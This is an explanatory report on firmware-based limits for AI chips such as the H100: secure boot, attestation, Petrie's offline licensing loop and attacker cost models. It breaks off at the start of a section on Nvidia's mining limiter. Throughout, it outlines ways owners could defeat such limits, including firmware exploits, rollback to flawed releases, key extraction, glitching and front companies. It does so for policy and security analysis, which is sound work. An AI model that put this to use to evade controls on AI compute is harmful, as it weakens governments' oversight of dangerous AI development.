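# Software-based enforcement of limits on AI accelerators against well-resourced attackers

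## How software limits on AI chips work and who would attack them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Once a manufacturer has sold a chip, it normally cannot control who uses it or for what. Researchers and governments have proposed placing limits on the chip itself, so that it works at full speed only for a permitted owner, in a permitted country or up to a permitted amount of computation, or at least reports how it is used.

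Software-based enforcement implements a chip's limits in code, mostly in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip or its board and controls how the hardware starts and operates. Code is cheap, and a manufacturer can send it to existing chips as an update, whereas building limits into dedicated circuits takes years and does nothing about chips already sold. But the code then sits on a machine held by the person whose use it may have to restrict.

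The most immediate reason for such limits is export control. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the rules assume somebody can check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it is passed on through a third country and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing power, but provide no means of doing any of this. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described chip smuggling as already under way and likely to grow. A limit that travels with the chip would, in principle, still apply after the chip was smuggled. The other reason is to prevent dangerous training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and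 colleagues, 2025) describes chips that compute only under licence. A government could use them to enforce safety rules on the largest training runs, and they could give rival states some confidence that the other side was keeping an agreement. American legislators have taken up part of the idea in the Chip Security Act.

### The chain of checks

A limit written in code is worth something only if the chip runs that code and no other. Manufacturers try to ensure this with digital signatures. The manufacturer holds a signing key, a secret number. To release a piece of firmware it computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and combines the fingerprint with the signing key to produce a signature. A matching public key lets anyone confirm that the signature belongs to that exact file, but does not let them produce a valid signature for a different one. From power-on, the chain then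 runs roughly like this:

1. The chip starts with its boot ROM, the first code it executes. The factory fixes this code in the silicon and nobody can replace it afterwards. An owner therefore cannot swap it out, but the manufacturer cannot repair it either, and a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip does.
2. The boot ROM loads the firmware and checks its signature against a public key that the factory has also fixed in the chip. If anyone has altered the file, even by one bit, the fingerprint no longer matches and the start-up halts. This start-up check is called secure boot.
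3. If the signature holds, the firmware takes over and applies the limit. It might look for a valid licence, or count operations, and slow the chip down or stop it when the conditions fail.
4. A counter that can only increase guards against a simple trick. Old firmware carries a perfectly good signature, so an owner could otherwise reload a release from before the manufacturer added the limit or fixed a flaw. With rollback protection the chip compares the version of the firmware with the counter, during start-up, and rejects anything older.
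5. The driver, a program on the host computer, passes work from the operating system to the chip. The owner administers that computer and can modify or replace what runs on it. A limit that exists only in the driver is accordingly weak, and the firmware has to check anything that matters.
6. Attestation lets an outsider see the result. The regulator or manufacturer sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it together with its identity and the fingerprints of the code it has loaded, all signed with a secret key that belongs to that one chip. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an answer recorded on a better-behaved day.

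Much of this exists already. Drawing on an earlier analysis by the research organisation RAND, Ansari describes the H100 as having keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a secure boot process that verifies signed firmware, and attestation reports that a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host's main processor can verify. A TEE is a part of a processor isolated so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter what runs there. O'Gara and colleagues therefore think that some limits need no new chip, only firmware or driver changes that use secure boot or a TEE.

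The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power draw, and added logic could compare those counts with a maximum set by a licence. Ansari rates this the cheapest way to measure how much computation a chip has done, but the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces.

Signed firmware with an exploitable error still passes every check in the chain, because a valid signature establishes only where the firmware came from. An owner who finds the error can take control after the checks have finished. Attestation may then continue to certify, correctly, that the approved firmware is loaded, but this no longer provides much assurance. The chain also depends on keeping a few keys secret. Anyone who obtains the manufacturer's signing key can make the chips accept any firmware, and anyone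 who extracts a chip's attestation key can forge that chip's reports.

### The owner as attacker

In most computer security, the owner of a machine and the designer of its defences both want to keep strangers out. The security features of the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), were developed for that situation. They let a cloud provider rent one machine to several customers without exposing one customer's data to another, but the RAND analysis that Ansari quotes acknowledges that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The CNAS report similarly acknowledges that manufacturers do not typically design commercial technology of this sort to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get round a mechanism, whether a hostile state or a company evading a regulation.

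Copy protection is a closer analogy. The maker of a film disc or games console gives the customer a device containing both the locked material and everything needed to unlock it, then relies on the device to unlock it only under the right conditions. The customer has unlimited time, can open the case, and can buy another device if he breaks the first. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) found proposals to govern AI through hardware very similar to digital rights management in design, enforcement and implementation. But unlike a copied film, which one person can distribute to everyone, an unlocked AI chip remains one chip, so a country that wants a large computing cluster needs to unlock thousands. Whether enforcement achieves anything therefore depends largely on how much work it takes to unlock each additional chip.

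In April 2024, Rohlf responded to two policy papers, one from CNAS and one from RAND, which proposed that chips verify a signed licence before running certain workloads. He accepted that such a mechanism could be built into circuits, firmware or both. Circuits are harder to defeat, but they add to the cost of every chip, take up silicon that could hold more computing cores, and are hard to change later. Firmware is much cheaper and can hold more complicated rules, and he saw Nvidia's existing confidential computing features as a possible base for it. He worried about what a state would do to that firmware once it had the chips.

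He argued that a state will probably be able to extract the firmware and reverse engineer it (work out from the binary how the program functions), and will look for flaws as it does so. It has a good chance of finding one. Programmers usually write TEE code in C, which requires them to manage memory by hand, and attackers commonly exploit memory errors to run their own instructions on a device. TEEs have also had mistakes in their cryptographic design and side channels, which let an attacker infer a secret from timing or power use.

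A manufacturer could obfuscate the binary by rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Rohlf wrote that no amount of obfuscation provides a security guarantee. The chip has to be able to execute the program, so an attacker who holds the chip already has the program in some form and only needs to put in the work to understand it. Cryptographic theory is more precise about what obfuscation can protect, but a manufacturer that ships ordinary obfuscated firmware has no proof of how many weeks or years it will resist an attacker.

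An attacker can also start from the source code instead of the binary. Rohlf advised designers to assume that states will target the source code where engineers write it, as well as the engineers' own devices. He also expected any software-based limit to be open to supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a product before it reaches the user, for example in the system that builds the firmware or in an update. Extracted firmware and stolen source code give the attacker knowledge, but secure boot will still reject an altered version, and he still has to find a usable flaw. A compromised build system is more useful to him because the manufacturer then signs his code and the chips accept it.

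Rohlf concluded that designers should assume an adversary will find and exploit any weakness, so the implementation must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. CNAS had pointed to the Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that protects its secrets, as a component with a respectable security record. Rohlf agreed that it had largely held up, but replied that nobody has put as many resources into attacking it as they would into defeating export controls, because an unlocked iPhone does less damage than a failed export-control regime. That seems right. The iPhone's record shows that a careful company can frustrate many capable attackers for years, but it doesn't show whether the company could hold off an attacker with a national budget.

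CNAS proposed a hardened security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date, forcing users to install the fix when someone discovered a flaw. Rohlf thought patching would be harder than this because the adversary has the device. A forced update fixes the flaw if the manufacturer learns of it before the owner exploits it and old firmware stops working after a deadline. But an owner who has already taken control of the code that enforces the deadline has no reason to install the update.

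Rohlf therefore argued that defeating the mechanism must be extremely expensive, and that the attacker's cost should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. If every chip runs the same firmware and that firmware contains one memory error, an attacker can develop a single exploit and use it on all of them. The cost could be much higher if each chip holds its own key, derived from microscopic manufacturing differences by a circuit called a physical unclonable function, and the attacker needs custom hardware to extract each key. He added that the mechanism is pointless unless every chip powerful enough to fall under the rules has it, because buyers will otherwise choose unrestricted chips.

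Rohlf's essay argues for pessimistic assumptions by considering how attackers work, but it gives no probabilities or prices. The strength of the argument depends on how capable the attacker actually is.

### What counts as well-resourced

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written to help AI companies protect their trained models from theft, sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions unchanged. The 2024 report also draws on interviews and workshops with experts to estimate how likely one operation in each category is to succeed with a given method. The last two columns of the table below show the estimates for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw (a "zero-day") and for breaking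 through the physical security of hardware.

| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | Finds and exploits an unknown flaw | Penetrates hardware security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | days | $1,000 | up to 20% | up to 20% |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | weeks | $10,000 | 20–40% | up to 20% |
| OC3: crime syndicates, insiders | 10 | months | $1 million | 60–80% | up to 20% |
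| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 | a year | $10 million | over 80% | 20–40% |
| OC5: their top-priority operations | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | over 80% | 40–60% |

The other routes on Rohlf's list also look promising for a state. RAND put the chance of reaching a target through code that the target builds into its own software at over 80% for both OC4 and OC5. It put the chance of success through bribery at 60–80% for OC4 and over 80% for OC5. An insider, such as a senior member of a research team, counts as OC3 and has far less money than a syndicate but has access that the syndicate lacks. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

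These figures may not carry over directly to AI chips. The experts were judging attempts to steal model weights from an average technology company with only basic defences, so the percentages for software flaws are probably too high for hardened firmware from a large chip maker. The hardware penetration column is a better guide because the experts assumed that the defence was in place. However, it covers a single operation against a single target, while the owner of a few thousand chips can fail repeatedly on the same design and learn from each failure. The experts also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower categories, and their answers on side-channel attacks varied particularly widely.

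Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, divides attackers of chip-level limits into three tiers by what they can do to a device in their possession. Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to avoid a licence fee or a reporting duty. They will mostly use logical attacks, such as modifying firmware where secure boot is weak or exploiting a mistake in how the chip validates licences, and he thinks existing techniques can in principle handle them. Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. With commercial equipment, they can read secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage so that it makes an error at a chosen check, which is called glitching. Tier 3 consists of nation states with a semiconductor failure-analysis laboratory, which can open the package, probe the wiring and edit individual circuits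 with an ion beam.

He concludes from this that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. He argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state, and he worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would spread across a whole production run. In his view, a limit is good enough if bypassing it costs Tiers 1 and 2 more than obeying it, and if a Tier 3 attack leaves traces that inspectors can find later. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of diversion and do not claim to make it impossible.

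Tamper evidence is a sensible standard for a treaty between states that admit inspectors. It helps less with smuggled chips, because nobody inspects a hidden data centre. CNAS also regards tamper evidence as a useful intermediate step, but only where occasional physical inspection is possible. Tamper evidence can also miss software attacks, since an exploit that takes control of the firmware may leave no physical mark on the package. Laboratory work that is far too slow for unlocking 10,000 chips may well be worth doing on ten of them, if it exposes a flaw that all the others share.

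### The cost of one chip and of a hundred thousand

A simple formula makes Rohlf's condition easier to apply. Let F be the cost of developing an attack, c the cost of carrying it out on each chip, and n the number of chips. The total is

C(n) = F + c·n

and the average cost per chip is F/n + c. As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero and the average settles near c. A scalable attack is one with a small c: once developed, it can be repeated on many chips at little extra cost. In a per-chip attack c stays high however many chips the attacker has already done.

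The amounts in this example are invented. Suppose that finding a flaw in the shared firmware and turning it into a reliable tool costs F = $50 million, and that running the tool costs c = $10 per chip. The total for 100,000 chips is $51 million, or $510 each. Now suppose the attacker has to extract a separate key from every chip. Working out the method costs only F = $5 million, but each extraction takes c = $20,000 in skilled labour and equipment time. The total for 100,000 chips is then $2.005 billion, or $20,050 each, which is about 39 times the total for the firmware attack even though the method cost a tenth as much to develop.

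Data-centre accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so this estimate also assumes a round price of $30,000 per chip. The firmware attack then adds 1.7% to the cost of a chip, which a buyer would hardly notice. Key extraction adds about 67%, which a government that badly wants computing power might still pay. The two attacks cost the same at about 2,250 chips, and below that number it is cheaper to extract the keys one by one. A mechanism that makes a large cluster very expensive to unlock may therefore do little to stop someone who needs only a few hundred chips.

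An operation in RAND's OC4 category, with a budget of $10 million, could not afford to develop the firmware attack but could extract the keys of 250 chips. An OC5 operation, with $1 billion, could pay for the firmware attack twenty times over, but extracting keys would use up its budget at just under 50,000 chips.

These calculations probably overstate what an attack would cost a state. RAND warns against judging security by the full cost of an attack, because states maintain teams, tools and laboratories that they use many times, so each additional operation costs much less. In the formula, such prior investment mainly reduces F. If it reduced F for the firmware attack from $50 million to $5 million, the average cost over 100,000 chips would fall from $510 to $60 per chip. For key extraction, removing F would save $50 per chip and leave a cost of $20,000.

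Patching the flaw raises the attacker's cost per chip. If the manufacturer patched it five times, each time early enough to force the attacker to develop a new exploit at full price and apply it again, the six rounds would cost $3,060 a chip, still about a tenth of the purchase price. Better code and faster patches increase F or make the attacker pay it more often. They raise c much less, because every chip of a given model runs the same firmware and an exploit for one will usually work on the rest. To raise c, each chip needs something unique that its owner cannot read out with software, such as a key held in well-protected hardware.

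## Offline licensing delivered as a firmware update

An offline licence is a small signed file that allows one particular chip to do a limited amount of work. The owner can carry the file to the machine by hand, so the chip needs no network connection. Once the chip has used up its allowance, it stops until the owner supplies another licence. CNAS and RAND both outlined the idea in January 2024. Later that year, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) developed it into the most detailed public design for putting such a limit in firmware.

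Petrie wanted the simplest version a manufacturer could deploy within a year, ideally as an update to chips it had already sold. It was meant to cause little trouble for owners with regulatory approval and make the chips as hard as possible for anyone else to use. He acknowledged that without new hardware the design would be vulnerable to physical attack, but he relied on such attacks needing expensive equipment and being hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

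### The licence and the loop

Each licence contains three pieces of information and a signature:

- The device ID names the one chip that may use the licence.
- The licence ID is a number that rises with each new licence for that chip.
- The allowance is the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces its circuits.
- The regulator signs all of this with its private key, so that the chip can recognise a genuine licence.

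Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track how long a chip is in use, which is easy to write rules about. Cycle counts don't show what the chip is computing, but he only wanted to switch chips on or off.

His example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

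How long the licence lasts depends on the chip's clock speed. The H100 NVL product brief from NVIDIA (2024) gives a base speed of 1,080 MHz, at which the same licence would last 10.7 days, and a boost speed of 1,785 MHz, at which it would last 6.5 days. The licence has no fixed expiry date, because an unpowered chip uses none of it.

From power-on, the chip goes through this loop:

1. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and starts it.
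2. The firmware looks for a licence in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. It accepts a licence only if the device ID matches its own, the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible number and the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it has none and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip records the licence ID as used, adds the allowance to a meter and begins normal work.
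5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The chip has to record the licence before it starts working. Otherwise an owner could cut the power before the record was made and use the same licence again. As a result, an honest owner who switches off the chip partway through a licence loses the rest of it. Petrie accepted this because saving the remaining balance safely would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot.

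A small error in these checks can defeat them. O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, later described a chip that rejects any licence ID *lower* than the last one used. Taken literally, that rule would accept the last licence repeatedly, whereas Petrie's original wording requires a higher number. Firmware with this error would pass secure boot but would not enforce the licence limit.

The chip also needs the regulator's public key to check the licence. Petrie puts that key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. An update can then replace the key if the regulator loses control of the matching private key. But anyone who can get firmware signed by the manufacturer can also substitute their own key and issue themselves licences.

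### Remembering used licences

The check on licence IDs works only if the owner cannot erase the chip's record of used IDs. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for this record because the owner can usually write to it. Signing the record would stop the owner from forging a new one, but they could still save a copy of the old record and restore it after using a licence.

Petrie prefers to solve this with the kind of one-way counter that already provides rollback protection. Chips often contain fuses that they can blow but cannot restore. If the chip blows one fuse for each licence, the number of blown fuses gives the highest licence ID used so far, and the owner cannot lower that number with software.

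The difficulty is that fuses are scarce. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 of them and a working life of five years, each licence has to cover

1,826 days ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days,

or about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles at 1.7 GHz. With 30 spare bits the figure rises to 61 days. This weakens the regulator's hand in an emergency, because a chip that has just loaded a licence can run to the end of it whatever the regulator decides.

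Restarts make the shortage worse. A chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off, so every restart uses up a licence and therefore a fuse. A chip that has 100 spare fuses and restarts once a week would run out in less than two years, and larger allowances would not help.

Petrie offers an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a fresh random number, which prevents old replies from being reused, as in attestation. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs it if the chip is on its approved list. The signed reply unlocks a set amount of work. This method needs no permanent record, and owners cannot save up licences for future starts.

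However, the regulator has to answer whenever a chip restarts. A company whose data centre loses power could not resume work until replies arrived for every chip, and an outage at the regulator would keep approved chips idle. The regulator would also have to keep its private key available to an automated service at all times, which exposes the key more than signing a batch of licences once a month. For an isolated data centre, someone would have to carry the messages in and out.

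### The attacks and their countermeasures

Petrie listed the ways an owner might escape the scheme and proposed a defence against most of them. He thought it most important to stop attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, but he did not rate each attack on that basis, so the last column of this table is inferred from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Countermeasure | Cheap to repeat on many chips? |
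|---|---|---|
| Run modified firmware | Secure boot | Yes, with a software flaw in the check; no, if the owner must disturb each chip's voltage |
| Run old signed firmware | Rollback counter, with attestation that it has moved | Yes, wherever the counter is still low |
| Reuse a licence | One-way record, or a fresh request at each start | Yes, if the owner can rewrite the record |
| Use one licence on many chips | A unique device ID that is very hard to change | Yes, if software can change the ID |
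| Tamper with the meter | Compare several meters and cancel the allowance if they disagree | Yes, if software can reach the meters; no, if the owner must alter wiring |
| Run work that avoids the usage checks | Tie the checks to frequent operations that are hard to disable | Yes, because the method is itself a program |
| Disable the halt | Depends on how the manufacturer builds it | Yes, through a firmware flaw; no, through physical changes |
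| Obtain the regulator's private key | Require several regulators to sign | Yes, on every chip |
| Obtain the manufacturer's signing key, or bribe or plant an employee | Keep the key secure | Yes, on every chip that accepts the resulting firmware |
| Stockpile licences | Demand proof that old licences have been used | Limited by the number of licences the regulator issues |

Nearly all the attacks that require few resources target code or keys. Petrie's argument that attacks will be hard to apply to thousands of chips is therefore reasonable for rewiring a meter or opening a package, but not for exploiting a programming error.

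A consistency check against meter tampering deters nobody unless failure has a penalty, and Petrie suggests cancelling whatever remains of the licence. But chips that nobody has tampered with will sometimes fail the check too. If each chip had only one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would average between two and three a day. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about tamper alarms, which could interrupt training even if they are rare on any given chip.

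Copied device IDs are harder to rule out when the attacker has a laboratory that can extract a chip's attestation key. To address this in location checks, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This is promising, but recognising a handful of chips is much easier than telling apart a hundred thousand when some owners are trying to make their chips imitate others.

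To protect against theft of the regulator's key, Petrie suggests making the chip require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. A thief would then have to steal several keys. This doesn't protect against theft of the manufacturer's signing key, because whoever controls the firmware can remove the requirement. A bribed employee of the manufacturer may not need the key, since he could add a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake and let his employer sign it.

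Stockpiling licences needs no technical skill. An owner who has saved ten 18-day licences for a chip can run it for six months after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require an attestation report showing that earlier licences have been used before it supplies more. Responsible owners also need spares, so the regulator cannot eliminate reserves entirely. A cluster of 10,000 chips on 18-day licences uses up about 550 a day, and a delayed licence can hold up a training run spread across all the chips.

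An attacker can also get round the scheme without tampering with the chip. A licence specifies which chip may run, but not where the chip is or who controls it. A smuggler can set up a front company in a permitted country, apply for licences in its name and forward the files to wherever the chips are. Petrie recognised that smuggled chips would require false applications, and proposes unannounced inspections, after which the regulator would stop licensing any missing chips. The firmware would enforce that decision once the chips' existing licences ran out, but people would first have to discover that the chips were missing.

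### What the H100's documentation supports

Petrie thought the H100 already had the two features he considered essential: firmware verification with rollback protection, and secure non-volatile memory. His evidence for the first was a short passage in NVIDIA's product brief, which says that a security component called the CEC checks the contents of the firmware memory before letting the processor start from it, and also provides rollback protection and key revocation. He inferred from this that the card must have secure memory somewhere, since it has to store the minimum firmware version.

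The inference is sound but limited. He acknowledged that nobody outside the company could tell how much of that memory was free, and it is also unclear whether licensing code could use it. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, a notice about the generation before the H100, describes the CEC as a separate chip that supplements security circuits inside the main processor. If the H100's counter is in the CEC, licensing firmware on the main processor would need a protected way to write to it.

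The same notice shows that a retrofit cannot assume every card has these features. During a shortage of CEC chips, the company offered versions of six products, including the 80-gigabyte A100 card, without the chips. Those versions kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. A licensing update might still run on them, but a regulator could not use attestation to verify that the owner had installed it.

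The product brief for the H100 NVL lists remote attestation but does not specify whether the attestation report includes the rollback counter, which Petrie wanted regulators to see. He hoped the manufacturer could add it as another field.

According to NVIDIA, it developed these protections over several generations of data-centre processors, beginning with firmware authentication in the Volta V100. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against induced faults, and Hopper, the H100's generation, added a root of trust on the processor itself. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that customers who use its Secure AI features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no support for returning to 1.7.1 or earlier, but it does not specify whether a hardware counter prevents the downgrade.

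The documents make it plausible that an H100 could run Petrie's design, but they contain much less evidence on whether the design would withstand an owner who wanted to break it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, looked at using the H100's confidential computing features between rival states and warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced national attackers. A year after Petrie's paper, O'Gara and colleagues still listed whether existing secure boot is adequate for protecting licences as an open research question.

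### Flawed releases and owners who do not update

The licensing firmware may contain a mistake even if secure boot works as intended. Petrie saw that rollback protection only partly addresses this, because the counter sets a minimum version and allows every signed release above it.

Suppose a manufacturer has issued releases 8 to 13. Release 12 has a flaw that lets an owner switch off the licence check, and release 13 fixes it. A chip whose counter is at 13 will reject release 12, but a chip last updated to release 8 will accept any later release, including 12, because the manufacturer's signature on that file is still valid. The owner can deliberately install the flawed release years after the fix came out. Petrie writes that the flaw could be "exploited indefinitely" on such chips.

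An owner who hopes to escape therefore has a reason to leave his counter low, since each new release gives him another chance at a usable flaw. If each release independently had a 10% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one of ten releases did would be 65%. Real releases share most of their code, so the chances are not independent, but the owner still needs only one flawed release.

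Petrie recommends testing each release thoroughly. If someone still finds a flaw, the manufacturer should fix it and tell owners to install the new version and raise the counter. But the owners whose compliance matters most are the least willing to do this. Honest owners can also have good reasons to delay, because a new version may be faulty. NVIDIA advises customers to use Hopper firmware 1.7.0 in one protected mode because 1.6.0 could make a processor drop off its connection during start-up. Because the counter never goes down, an owner who installs a faulty update cannot return to the version that worked.

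The regulator could press owners to install the update by refusing a new licence until the chip returns an attestation report showing the repaired firmware and the raised counter. Petrie does not spell out this rule, but his design has most of what it requires, since he recommends attestation for checking both the counter and the use of old licences. If an owner had one 18-day licence in use and one in reserve, a chip running continuously would have to install the update within about 36 days or stop.

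Offline licensing delivered as a firmware update would work well against an owner who has no working exploit and needs the chip every day. Owners would have to update to keep using their chips, so even companies that are merely slow to update would have to do it. The regulator would also get a list of chips that have not been updated, which inspectors could use.

Delivering licences as firmware updates, like the forced updates that CNAS proposed, does nothing about an owner who has already taken control of the licence check. Publishing a repair can also help attackers who had missed the flaw, because they can compare the new firmware with the old to see what changed. They can then exploit the flaw without interrupting their work, provided they do so before their current licences run out.

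A firmware flaw remains after a chip runs out of licences, and the halted chip must still run firmware to read the next one. If the flaw is in the code that reads licence files, an owner can keep trying to exploit it on a chip that has refused to compute for months. A smuggler could also buy chips, leave their counters untouched and wait for someone to discover a flaw in any firmware release the chips accept. He would lose money as the chips aged, but the regulator would have no further way to make him update them.

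The rule also depends on attestation, which an owner can defeat with an exploit that takes control after start-up or with an extracted attestation key. The owner could then keep applying for licences he no longer needs, to avoid attracting attention.

The earlier estimate that five patches would multiply the cost of a firmware attack by six depends on each patch reaching the attacker's chips. Conditional licences make that a fair assumption for chips that still need licences from the regulator, but the attacker pays the development cost only once for chips he has already unlocked.

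### Firmware as a stopgap

Petrie argued for firmware licensing mainly because it could be deployed soon, and he did not present it as a permanent solution. He estimated that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and could deploy it within a year. A better version built into new hardware would take two to four years. He expected the work to be simpler than the cryptocurrency-mining limit that NVIDIA added to gaming cards in 2021, because licensing firmware doesn't need to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. He made these rough estimates without access to the chips' internal design.

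An update could also reach some of the chips already sold, if their owners install it. O'Gara and colleagues expect the number of these chips to grow with each year of delay. Petrie suggested making the update compulsory or, where that was impossible, linking it to the owner's warranty or to easy approval of future purchases. These measures are unlikely to get someone to install the update if they hold smuggled chips and never expect to deal with the manufacturer.

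Petrie also argued that starting with firmware would make it easier to introduce better hardware later. The regulator would have to decide who qualifies for a licence, build an application system, protect its private key and arrange inspections. The hardware version could use the same licence format, so this work would carry over. He wanted the manufacturer to distribute licences but not approve them, since it might worry about bad publicity from refusing a customer. Even if somebody broke the firmware in its first year, governments would have learned how to run the scheme. This part of his argument seems the most durable, because it does not depend on the code being secure.

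But the stopgap might have to last longer than Ansari's dates suggest. He cites the CNAS report's estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Firmware would therefore have to provide much of the enforcement for five and a half to eight years, giving a state plenty of time to find one flawed release.

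How useful an imperfect limit is depends largely on what governments would allow in exchange for the update. CNAS suggested early firmware licences as an extra precaution for exports that were already going ahead to places with a high risk of smuggling. An imperfect limit would still be useful there. It would make stolen chips worthless to most thieves, and an ordinary reseller probably couldn't get around it. If a state defeated it, the situation would be no worse than before, since the chips would have been exported anyway.

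Petrie also suggested that manufacturers might adopt the mechanism if it let them sell chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. This is a strong incentive, but it makes a failure much more serious, because the buyer would then have unrestricted computing power that they could not have bought legally without the scheme. Rohlf's demand for a near-perfect implementation therefore fully applies to these sales.

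Petrie proposed outside auditors, independent attack testing and rewards for researchers who reported flaws privately, to find mistakes before an adversary did. He thought governments might also relax export controls if these efforts found no significant bugs. The testing would be valuable, but relaxing controls on that basis is hard to justify, because a state that had found a flaw would have a strong incentive to keep it secret until the chips arrived.

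Ansari points out that many importing countries will find licensing politically unacceptable because the power to withhold licences gives a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, leverage over everyone else's computing. Signatures from several governments could spread that power, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Two years after Petrie's paper, there was still no public sign of the prototype he thought would take three months to build. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing for AI chips as being at an early stage. In April 2026, Ansari placed hardware-enforced licensing in his "requires R&D" category, which covers technically plausible mechanisms that lack working prototypes. Intel On Demand, one related commercial product, requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain functions of a processor. It shows that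 a manufacturer can sell chips this way, but its customers have far less to gain from breaking the lock than a state barred from buying AI chips.

The closest recent academic work has moved away from firmware. Forzani's *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026) presents a module that shuts down or slows an AI system when a trusted outside monitor sends it an authenticated 64-byte message. The module is designed without a software interface that someone could use to bypass it. It is an emergency switch and does not issue or count licences, so it doesn't test Petrie's loop. Petrie himself later designed a licence check in dedicated circuits. The policy proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists offline licensing as an option for enforcing export rules, but warns that some of the mechanisms it lists may need years of research to become secure.

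The lack of a prototype is weak evidence that the design is difficult. An outside researcher could test the loop on an open processor but could not install it on a normal H100, because secure boot rejects firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. The manufacturer has little commercial reason to build a restriction that governments have not asked for or offered to reward.

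## Nvidia's mining limiter and the 2022 theft of its source code

Nvidia has already tried this kind of software limit on a large scale, though on gaming cards rather than AI chips. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It soon extended the limit to most cards in the same family under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR). The people who wanted to break the limit owned the cards, could buy more, and lost money every day that it worked.

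### What the limiter did

Miners compete to find a number that, when combined with recent transactions and hashed, produces a result that meets the network's target. The first to find one earns new coins. A card tries one number after another, so its income depends on its hash rate, the number of guesses it makes each second, usually given in millions (MH/s). Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that an RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day. Professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, and gamers were finding store shelves empty.

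Nvidia said it wanted cards to reach gamers. Smith and Cutress thought it also had commercial reasons. On the day Nvidia announced the limit, it also announced a line of mining cards without display outputs, which it could price separately. Gamers would have no use for these cards second-hand, so miners could not flood the used market with them when mining became unprofitable. A flood of used cards after the previous boom had hurt Nvidia badly.

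According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the RTX 3060's driver looked for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50% when it detected them. Nvidia did not say which attributes. Owners can replace a driver, so Smith and Cutress warned that miners would need to hack only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060.

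Nvidia answered that the limit did not depend on the driver alone. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company's description of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. This meant that the firmware and driver had to pass signature checks, so an owner could not simply delete the mining check from the driver and load the edited copy. The driver also checked for other signs of a mining rig, such as a card with no monitor attached or a very narrow connection to the computer.

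Nvidia did not try to limit the cards it had already sold. Their owners had unrestricted drivers and could keep using them.

### How it failed

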